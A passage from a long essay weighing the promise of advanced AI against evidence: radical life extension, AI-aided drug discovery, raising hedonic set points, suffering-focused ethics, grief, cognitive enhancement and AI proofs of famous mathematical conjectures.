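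Drugs against ageing are harder to test. Suppose researchers recruit 10,000 people aged 70 and give half of them a drug that halves the risk of death. After a year, about 112 untreated people and 56 treated people would have died, a difference too large to be chance. Among 30-year-olds, the figures would be three or four deaths and about two, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither trial could show that anybody will live to 150. Amodei accepts that scientists might double the human lifespan and not know it for some time. He thinks the field may most need a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that quickly shows whether a treatment is working.

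His forecasts include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years.

Amodei defends the figure of 150 partly by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. For a 30-year-old to expect to reach 150, the time it takes for the risk of death to double would have to rise from eight years to about 26, which is unlike anything medicine has done before.

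### The evidence against radical life extension

Gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990, according to *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024). The study looked at death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Only South Korea and Hong Kong had achieved radical life extension, defined as a gain of three years of life expectancy per decade, and only for a limited time. The researchers think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will ever reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing, sportärztezeitung reports.

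The formula predicts this slowdown. Once few people die young, most further gains must come from extending the lives of old people, who face high risks from many diseases at once. William Mair, a biologist quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), observes that average life expectancy rose over the period but the maximum lifespan did not. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record.

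These findings undermine Amodei's appeal to the trend, but they don't rule out his forecast, because Olshansky and his colleagues make an exception for treatments that slow ageing itself. In Flood's *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that older medicine treated the symptoms of ageing, while companies are now trying to treat its causes, though it admits that no such therapy is yet in wide use. The effort to treat causes is a good reason to expect faster progress eventually, but it doesn't show when that progress will come.

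Amodei also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not how a human could. Results in rodents may not hold in people. Eating less makes many laboratory mice live considerably longer, but of two American teams that tested this on rhesus monkeys for decades, only one found that the monkeys lived longer.

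Kurzweil gives exact dates, so his predictions are easier to check. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker collected some of his failures. In 2009, Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. He also expected scanners to show the living brain in very fine detail in the 2020s, but their resolution has hardly improved since 2000. More broadly, Becker objects that exponential trends always end. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food, and new ideas get harder to find. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. Becker answers that nothing guarantees the new one will arrive on time.

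Becker judged AI less well. He quoted a 2024 warning that another "AI winter", a long period of slow progress, might come soon, but it never came. Kurzweil did much better, predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat people at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. Many of his worst predictions concern bodies and brains, where researchers have to wait for experiments on living tissue. His record is therefore a better reason to expect powerful AI than to expect an end to ageing by 2030.

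### What AI has delivered so far

The strongest evidence that AI already improves medical care comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, software marked suspicious areas and determined whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Earlier results showed that the software also cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

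The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% difference that could easily be chance. The researchers didn't test whether AI saved lives. Finding more tumours helps only if earlier treatment improves the outcome, and some tumours would never have caused harm.

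AI is also beginning to do the inventive work that Amodei has in mind. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that a general-purpose language model could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of 322 small proteins based on the model's designs (10.9%) bound to their targets in laboratory tests, with at least one success for each of five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. In a second experiment, the model rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions worked.

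RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a reported success rate of 19% in the paper that introduced it, though the comparison with GPT-6 is rough because the two were tested on different sets of targets. GPT-6's results are impressive mainly because it is a general model, and a system that can also read papers and plan experiments is closer to Amodei's virtual biologist than one that only designs proteins. But a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a safe, effective medicine.

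AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) found no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

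Drugs discovered with AI have so far passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, more often than other drugs. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that this advantage may not last in later trials, which test whether a drug works. Verge Genomics' high-profile drug for ALS, a nerve disease, never got past an early trial. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. If AI made every drug pass phase 1 and changed nothing else, only about 9% would pass all three.

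Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has produced some of the most promising results. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients that Insilico reported in 2025, the lung capacity of those on the highest dose rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks, while it fell by 20 in those on a placebo. Larger trials are needed to show whether the improvement lasts. *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a later analysis in which the drug appeared to lower patients' biological age, as estimated from proteins in the blood by six "ageing clocks".

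This is weak evidence that rentosertib slows ageing, because a drug that relieves a lung disease might change the proteins in a patient's blood without making the rest of the body younger. This possibility shows why Amodei wants a biomarker that a drug can't improve without also improving health.

The drugs now in trials were designed with much weaker AI than exists today. Their record is therefore weak evidence of what current systems could design, but it is more useful for estimating how long testing takes.

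### Whether a very long life would be good

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that nobody has good reason to want to live for ever. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek in which a potion has kept Elina Makropulos at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the potion again and dies.

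Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire depends on being alive anyway, as when someone who expects to be here next week wants a toothache treated. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
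2. A person whose character stays the same can have only a limited range of these desires.
3. An endless life would eventually use them up and leave the person bored, like Elina.
4. If the person's character changed enough to produce new ones, the later life would no longer serve the aims that made the earlier person want to survive.
5. An endless life would therefore be either tedious or not worth wanting for the person who has to choose it now.

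Williams did not think this made death at 80 a good thing, because he held that death is usually bad for someone who still has categorical desires. His argument includes no estimate of how long those desires last. Some people might run out of them after 300 years and others after 30,000.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), mainly by attacking the third step. He agreed that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove they can overcome a fear of heights has no reason to climb it again. But people can enjoy music, good food, sex or prayer over and over if they leave enough time in between. Fischer also thought Williams asked too much of an endless life by requiring it to be absorbing all the time, since ordinary lives contain plenty of dull weeks and are still worth living.

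Fischer objected to the fourth step by pointing out that people already look forward to futures in which they will have changed. A 20-year-old can want to reach 60 while knowing that a 60-year-old cares about different things. The changes only need to come about in a way the person can accept, for example through experience and reflection.

A defender of Williams could say that repeatable pleasures, such as eating lunch, are only conditional desires because nobody stays alive for them. That may be true of lunch, but many people would give music or the company of friends as reasons to want another year. In *Immortality without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa questioned the psychology behind Williams's argument. They distinguished boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom, a lasting failure to take an interest in anything, and argued that endless life need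 not produce the habitual kind.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argued that limited time makes people choose what matters most, and that loss and danger help give ideas such as health and courage their meaning. Without death, he thought, people might not value things in anything like the way they do now. Sarosiek similarly argues against Kurzweil that a body that can't perish would leave nothing at stake.

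Both objections are much weaker against the lives that medicine could offer. Someone with a 0.07% yearly risk of death will still die, can still lose friends, and still has to decide what to do first. They could also stop taking the treatment, as Elina did. That option has a drawback, since a person tired of life at 500 would have to decide to die and tell their friends, whereas most people today don't have to make that decision.

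The fourth step remains a problem for very long lives. After several centuries, a person might have forgotten their first family and abandoned every aim they once had. Vinge had the same worry about minds that grow for thousands of years. Suppose a 30-year-old's concern for their own future life halves with each century. The 1,400 years would then count for about 130 years today, against about 40 for an ordinary remaining lifetime. The gain would be much smaller than without this discount, but still more than another whole life.

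### Unequal access, slow turnover and entrenched power

The richest Americans already live a dozen years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker, and Sarosiek expects advanced biotechnology to remain a privilege of the few. Amodei is more optimistic because new medicines generally get used once they exist. Many pills become cheap after their patents expire, though therapies tailored to each patient may stay expensive longer. Governments would also have a financial reason to pay for rejuvenation, since a healthy 80-year-old needs less care and can work.

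Even a temporary gap in access to a treatment would be serious, because people who die waiting for it can't catch up later, as someone who gets a mobile phone 20 years late can. The philosopher John K. Davis argues in *New Methuselahs* (2018) that such a gap doesn't justify withholding the treatment from people who can afford it, because they would lose far more than everyone else would gain. His argument counts against a ban, but governments could still tax the treatment and use the money to widen access.

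A population in which people hardly ever died would also have very few young people. If eight billion people each had a 0.07% yearly risk of death, about 5.6 million would die each year. Keeping the population steady would allow only that many births a year, compared with roughly 130 million today, and only about 2% of people would be under 30, compared with nearly half now. If births stayed at 130 million a year instead, the population would eventually approach 180 billion.

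Fewer newcomers might mean fewer new ideas. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a study of 452 leading life scientists who died in the middle of their careers. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more, and many of the outsiders' papers were cited unusually often. The effect is modest, and it would matter less for science if AI did most of the research. It could matter more for moral and political views. Old people would still have an interest in defending positions they had spent a century building, even if younger brains made them more open to change.

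The danger is greatest in politics, where longer lives could keep dictators in power for longer. Stalin, Mao and Franco all ruled until they died. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) found that economic growth tended to change after a national leader died of natural causes or in an accident, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies. A ruler's death creates a chance for reform, though reform doesn't always follow, as three generations of Kim family rule in North Korea show.

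In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed testing objections that may come more from habit than from reason by imagining the change in reverse. If people already lived for 1,400 years, hardly anyone would suggest killing them at 80 to make room for new politicians and professors. Term limits and fixed appointments could provide much of the same turnover without anyone dying. They would work well for professors and judges, but a dictator can abolish them.

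## Less suffering and improved minds

A cure for ageing that left severe depression untouched would give some people more years of misery. Advocates of a Singularity therefore hope that medicine will also cure mental illness and pain, raise the mood that healthy people think of as normal, and enhance abilities such as intelligence, memory and feeling. Hardly anyone objects to treating illness, but the other two goals are more controversial because they would change healthy people.

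### Treating mental illness and pain

Amodei expects AI to cure or prevent most mental illness in the same five to ten years as most physical disease. Current drugs could be much better. In 2018, the psychiatrist Andrea Cipriani and his colleagues combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, with about 116,000 patients. Every drug worked better than a placebo, but the average patient on a drug did better than only about 62% of patients on a placebo.

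People who feel very little pain offer some clues to better drugs. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a woman in Scotland who, at 66, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is usually very painful. She had a rare deletion near the gene FAAH and a common variant of the gene itself. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than other people's. She was happy and talkative, scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and hadn't panicked in a recent car accident. But she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, and she forgot words in the middle of sentences.

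Drug companies had already tried to block the enzyme. One drug raised levels of the chemicals but didn't relieve arthritis pain in the knee. Another caused brain injuries in a French trial in 2016 and killed a volunteer, probably because it also acted on other enzymes. AI that designs more precise molecules might have prevented the death. It would not have made the knee drug work, because that drug acted on its target as planned and failed because researchers didn't know enough about how pain works.

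### Why moods return to normal

In 1971, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell thought people get used to good and bad fortune as they get used to a smell, such as a new perfume. This idea is called the "hedonic treadmill". Brickman and Campbell expected people to return to a neutral mood, but according to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, later research found that most people are happy most of the time. People's set point, the mood they tend to return to, is therefore usually above neutral.

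Psychologists estimate how much of this people inherit by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary. If r is the correlation between the twins' well-being, then

heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

Within a typical country, the correlation in well-being is about 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins, so genes account for about 38% of the differences between people. In *Worldwide Well-Being*, Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) used these figures to simulate twins in 157 countries, giving each country its real average well-being. In the combined data, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34, and heritability fell to 32%. This happened because twins also share a country, and average well-being ranges from 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland.

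These figures include temporary ups and downs. *Swedish Well-Being* reports a heritability of 60 to 70% for the part of well-being that stays stable through life.

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, overstates the limits of better surroundings. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that no purely environmental improvement can permanently change the brain's set point. But *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites lasting changes after unemployment and marriage, and the gap between Afghanistan and Finland is too large to dismiss. Better surroundings still leave large differences between people who live in the same place, and some people are miserable even in Finland.

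### Pearce's plan to raise the set point

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, compares the set point to a thermostat. When someone feels unusually good, the brain brings their mood back down, much as a thermostat turns down the heating when a room gets too warm. Heroin and cocaine trigger this correction, which is why users need more and more. Pearce wants to raise the set point itself, first with long-acting drugs and later by altering the genes of future children. He notes that some people already have a very high set point without being manic. In the early 1950s, many tuberculosis patients who took the drug iproniazid became exceptionally cheerful after a few weeks, and according to Pearce the effect did not wear off.

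Constant bliss would be dangerous. Rats that can stimulate their brains' reward circuits by pressing a lever will do so for days, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce instead proposes "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, in which mood still rises and falls with events (EA Forum, *David Pearce*). Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −10 to +10, and losing a job lowers it by 4. Pearce would move the whole range to between +10 and +30. Losing a job would still lower mood by 4, giving the person a reason to look for another, but their worst day would feel as good as their best day does now.

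The plan works only if a drop in pleasure can motivate people as well as pain does. Pearce points out that higher dopamine activity tends to make people more eager to act, so happy people need not be passive. A drop in pleasure could plausibly push someone to look for a job, but it is less plausible that it would make someone pull a hand off a hot stove fast enough. The woman in Scotland is an imperfect test, because she had almost no pain signal, whereas Pearce would keep the signal and make it pleasant. Mania is another warning because, as Pearce admits, it can lead to sleeplessness, grandiose ideas and reckless spending.

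Genetics is also a bigger obstacle than Pearce expected. Røysamb and colleagues note that the gene variants found so far explain only 1 to 2% of the differences in well-being. HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor to the original manifesto, acknowledges that thousands of variants each contribute a tiny amount. Pearce allowed about a thousand years for the whole project. Superintelligence might find the right combination of genes much sooner, but testing it would be slow without a reliable biomarker, which is also a problem for testing drugs against ageing.

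### Enlarging human abilities

Bostrom (2008), in *Letter from Utopia*, imagines a letter from a possible future person who asks today's humans to bring them into existence. The writer wants people to secure their lives, increase their pleasure and expand their minds. The writer argues for larger minds by comparison with music, which is valuable to people only because they have the ears and brains to enjoy it. A species without them would never know what it lacked, and humans may be missing other goods in the same way. The writer also values intelligence as a means, since people who understand more are less likely to lose their way.

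Humans already enjoy things that other animals can't, so it would be surprising if today's brains could appreciate everything worth appreciating. No one knows how much is missing. The letter-writer's enthusiasm is weak evidence, because someone could design a being that loved its life even if there was very little in it. Bostrom is aware of this danger, and the letter warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advises people to go slowly until they are wise enough to do it well.

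Current methods of enhancement achieve little. In 2020, Carl Roberts and his colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found that, on average, methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved mental performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth, while amphetamine had no clear effect. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues tested the same three drugs on 40 people who had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag with a weight limit. People worked longer on the drugs but made worse choices.

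School does more, with each extra year raising IQ by one to five points, according to a 2018 estimate by the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. Brain implants have so far mainly restored abilities that people have lost. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported an implant that let a woman with ALS communicate at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

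### Whether suffering matters more than happiness

People who hold suffering-focused views think that preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, matters more than creating happiness. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) defends this view with several thought experiments. In one, a traveller can visit either a planet where she could help 1,000 miserable beings live happily or an empty planet where she could create a million happy beings, but not both. Many people would choose to help the 1,000 who already exist.

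In another case, someone must choose between dying painlessly now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of simulated bliss. A person who refuses the torture seems to think no amount of pleasure can make up for that week. Some people would accept the bargain but might hesitate to impose it on someone else.

In a third case, 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment. Their temple will collapse and kill them in ten minutes, and nobody can prevent it, but someone could release a harmless gas that would make them ecstatic until then. Releasing the gas seems kind but hardly urgent, whereas turning mild pain into agony for 1,000 people would obviously be terrible.

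The planets example is weaker evidence than the monks example. A person might help the miserable beings simply because they already exist, without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. The monks exist in either case, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

The philosophers Knutsson and Vinding add that failing to relieve a person's agony leaves a victim with a complaint, while failing to create an extra happy person leaves no one to complain. They also find it plausible that happiness has no positive value of its own and that the best possible life is one with nothing wrong in it, though they say their priorities don't depend on this.

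### How the asymmetry changes the ranking

On a suffering-focused view, relief for people in the worst pain or despair comes first. Wealth and medicine matter mostly as means to that relief, and making comfortable people ecstatic ranks near the bottom. Pearce's plan does well on this view because it would abolish suffering, regardless of how one values the bliss it also promises.

Animals also become much more important. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive. Knutsson and Vinding say that billions of animals suffer severely in factory farms and slaughterhouses, and many more in the wild. Someone who agrees may value cheap meat grown without animals more than a cure for ageing. Such meat could end most of the suffering of farmed animals without anyone having to persuade the public to become vegetarian.

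Wild animals are harder to help. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her young survive to breed. If young fish can suffer, short lives that end badly are normal in nature, but nobody knows whether newly hatched fish feel anything. Pearce wants to redesign the whole living world. Anyone who tried would have to avoid mistakes such as saving young animals that then starve.

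Spreading life through space may look dangerous for the same reason. Suppose each new settlement adds 100 units of happiness and one unit of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally counts a net gain of 99 per settlement, while someone who gives suffering 200 times the weight counts a net loss of 100. Settlers might bring farms and wild animals with them, or create digital minds that can suffer. People who worry about this call these s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and many of them put making the future safe ahead of making it large.

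### Objections to the asymmetry

The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagined a choice between creating nothing and creating a world in which billions of people are ecstatic and one person has a brief toothache. If only minimising suffering matters, it is better to create nothing, a conclusion Hurka called absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories have worse implications and that nobody faces such a choice.

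A milder view is simpler to hold. Someone who gives suffering 200 times the weight of happiness would still create Hurka's world. Someone who thinks that only torture-level suffering can't be outweighed would create it too, but they would have to explain why one person's pain just above that threshold matters more than a million people's pain just below it.

A more alarming objection is that painlessly killing everyone would prevent all future suffering, so suffering-focused views imply that we should do it. This is a serious problem for the view that only the total amount of suffering matters. Most suffering-focused views also include rights or treat death as a harm, so they don't imply this. Knutsson and Vinding reply that ordinary utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, could justify giving everyone an agonizing death to make room for enough happier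 beings. That shows utilitarianism has a similar problem, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Another objection to suffering-focused ethics is that evolution may have biased people towards caring more about bad experiences than good ones, because a fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one mating adds only a few. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* sets out this objection and responds to it. A defender of the view could answer that evolution made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, so people are right to fear them more. But the researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that engineered minds need not have this imbalance. If he is right, a Singularity could create pleasures as intense as the worst pains, and only the arguments about consent and victims would still favour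 relieving suffering over creating pleasure.

### A parent who could switch off grief

The writer Louis Menand, quoted on AskPhilosophers, asked about a pill that would remove a bereaved person's sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite without weakening love or memory. The person could feel today as they would in six months anyway. In an exchange between two philosophers (Greenberg and Church, 2010), Sean Greenberg said that the pill would only reduce pain and would take away nothing essential. Jennifer Church noted that this assumes an emotion consists essentially of thoughts. If feelings are essential too, the pill would remove part of the grief.

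Many people worry that feeling better quickly would betray the person who died. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder (2017), in *Grief and Recovery*, report that bereaved people often recover within two or three months without any pill. A study that followed about 1,500 married people for nearly ten years found that those who coped well after a spouse's death had been in marriages much like everyone else's, so quick recovery is poor evidence of weak love. The philosopher Dan Moller still finds it regrettable, because he thinks it shows that the dead person was less important to the survivor than both had thought. Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder reject his argument, but they treat a complete absence of grief separately, because a person who feels no sadness may not fully grasp what they have lost.

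On this account, flipping the switch on the day of the death would be worse than flipping it three months later. *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* suggests that people actually fear that they will stop caring about the person they loved. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, sees a similar danger in philosophical consolation. The more completely an idea protects people from the pain of loss, the more it may loosen their attachment to those who are still alive.

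Real drugs might have this side effect. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* describes a trial of the addiction treatment naltrexone in people whose grief doesn't fade. The researchers hope the drug will reduce patients' yearning for the dead, but it will probably also make them feel less close to living people. The antidepressant citalopram had no effect on prolonged grief in a large trial.

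A good switch would have to preserve the parent's attachment to the child. Pearce's gradients might do that. The parent would be much less happy than before and would still want the child back, but would not be in agony. Someone who thinks love requires agony will reject even this, but the agony does serious harm. A Danish study published in 2003 found that mothers who had lost a child were about 40% more likely than other mothers to die in the years that followed. A stronger reason for caution is that other people might start to expect parents to use the switch, and employers might give grieving parents much less time off.

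### A woman whose friends no longer recognise her

If a woman expanded her memory, intelligence and emotions a little every year, her old friends might eventually be unable to follow her thoughts or recognise her character. One worry is that she would no longer exist and somebody else would have taken her place. Another is that she would still exist but no longer live as her true self.

Whether she still exists depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose view Wilkinson explains, thought this depends on physical and psychological continuity, and that the connections that matter come in degrees. Suppose the woman keeps 95% of her memories, aims and traits each year. After 50 years she would have only about 8% of the originals (0.95^50), though she would have changed little in any single year. On Parfit's view, no further fact settles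 whether she is "really" the same person, and she has less reason at the start to care about the person she will be in 50 years than about the person she will be next year.

Bostrom's letter-writer says the change could be as gradual as growing from a baby into an adult. The comparison is reassuring about whether a person would survive the change, but less so about what they would lose, because a baby has no career, beliefs or old friends to leave behind.

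The worry about her true self concerns authenticity. *The Medicalization of Love* quotes a warning from the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, that easing suffering might risk "undermining our true identity". It replies that massage, sex and couples therapy also change brain chemistry, and few people think that a couple who use them to become closer are being false to themselves. DeGrazia, an American philosopher, argues that most such objections to enhancement fail under a sensible account of identity.

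The bioethicist Erik Parens, whose view IEET summarises, traces the dispute to two ideas of authenticity. Critics of enhancement feel grateful for the traits they were given and see them as who they are. Supporters think people are true to themselves when they create themselves. The same drug can satisfy both ideas. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient, Tess, who felt so much better on Prozac that when she stopped taking it, she told him she was not herself.

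By that standard, the enhanced woman may be entirely authentic if she understood and wanted each change, but her friends have still lost a friend. They could enhance themselves to keep up with her, though they would then be changing to keep the friendship, whether or not they wanted larger minds.

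## Knowledge, peace and protection from catastrophe

People may not need larger minds to get answers to hard questions, because machines could find the answers. In 2026 this began to happen in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

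### What AI proved

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number x, about one whole number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these odds gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that, as one counts higher, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which for a limit of a million is 1,000.

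On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The journalist Kai Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. But Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof, which would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

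Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in one day. According to figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved about 230, or 6%. Lean had checked 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

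Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to speed up because it requires no experiments and a computer can check the answer, so AI's progress there is weak evidence of how soon it will settle questions in experimental sciences such as particle physics. Kai Williams raises the possibility that AI's problem-solving ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, though GPT-6's protein designs suggest that it extends at least some way.

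### Knowing, understanding and discovering

Until recently, mathematicians usually learned that a famous conjecture was true and why at about the same time. With AI proofs, they can learn that it is true before anyone understands why. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems, no fast algorithm can get even slightly closer to the best answer than current methods do (unless a whole class of hard problems turns out to be easy). OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness", but thought there was a lot to learn from it.

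Moshkovitz now knows that the conjecture is true, as she had always believed. With enough work she may come to understand why, but she can no longer be the first to prove it.

Bare knowledge is the weakest candidate for a final good. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but Tao (2026), a mathematician, points out that solving most of them would teach people nothing. If knowing a truth were valuable for its own sake, knowing that digit would have some value too. Even if only important truths count, a mathematical truth is important largely because it explains or connects other truths, so most of the value comes from understanding.

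Knowing that something is true can still be very useful. Mathematicians had written hundreds of papers on what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof turned those conditional results into theorems. The practical gain was smaller than it sounds, because AI had proved a weaker version in October. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this version already had most of the same implications for number theory. After that, mathematicians mainly wanted a full proof for its new ideas, which they can't use until someone understands them.

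Understanding has a better claim to be a final good. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) imagines that AI settles a question that has bothered him for years. He would be interested but not satisfied until he understood why the answer was true. Suppose an oracle answered every yes-or-no question in mathematics correctly but never gave a reason. Most mathematicians would probably feel that they still lacked what they wanted from mathematics. That suggests they value understanding for its own sake, although the feeling could be a habit from a time when understanding was the only way to get more theorems.

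Human understanding of proofs was certainly useful in May 2026, after OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only barely faster than n. The AI constructed sets with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε was 10^−38, and a human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised ε to about 0.014, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Within a week, people had also adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If AI learns to do this follow-up work as well, people will have much less practical reason to understand proofs, and the remaining reason will mostly be that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

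Discovery is different because only one person or team can be first. Professional Go players kept competing with each other after computers surpassed them, but as djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved. Tao compares good open problems to drinking water, which a country can run out of while surrounded by an ocean. Discovery is therefore like the positional goods that economic growth can't supply, and it becomes scarcer as answers become abundant. People can still work out a known proof without looking it up, and get the understanding and much of the pleasure. But they lose the chance to add something new, which matters most to those who count achievement as part of a good life.

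### How mathematicians responded

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' first thoughts on OpenAI's release. Roman Sauer was stunned that two solutions to very different problems used a favourite trick of his. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton said that open problems gave his field its structure and long-term goals, and accused OpenAI of eliminating them for money.

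In September 2026, before that release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Mathematicians used to have to invent new methods to solve famous problems, and others then simplified those methods over many years until they could teach them to students. A proof produced without this work may add a fact to the field without training anyone.

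András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks the purpose of mathematics is to increase public knowledge and understanding, and that giving researchers a rewarding experience is no reason to keep AI away from a problem. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a quick cure from AI because they value the experience of running experiments.

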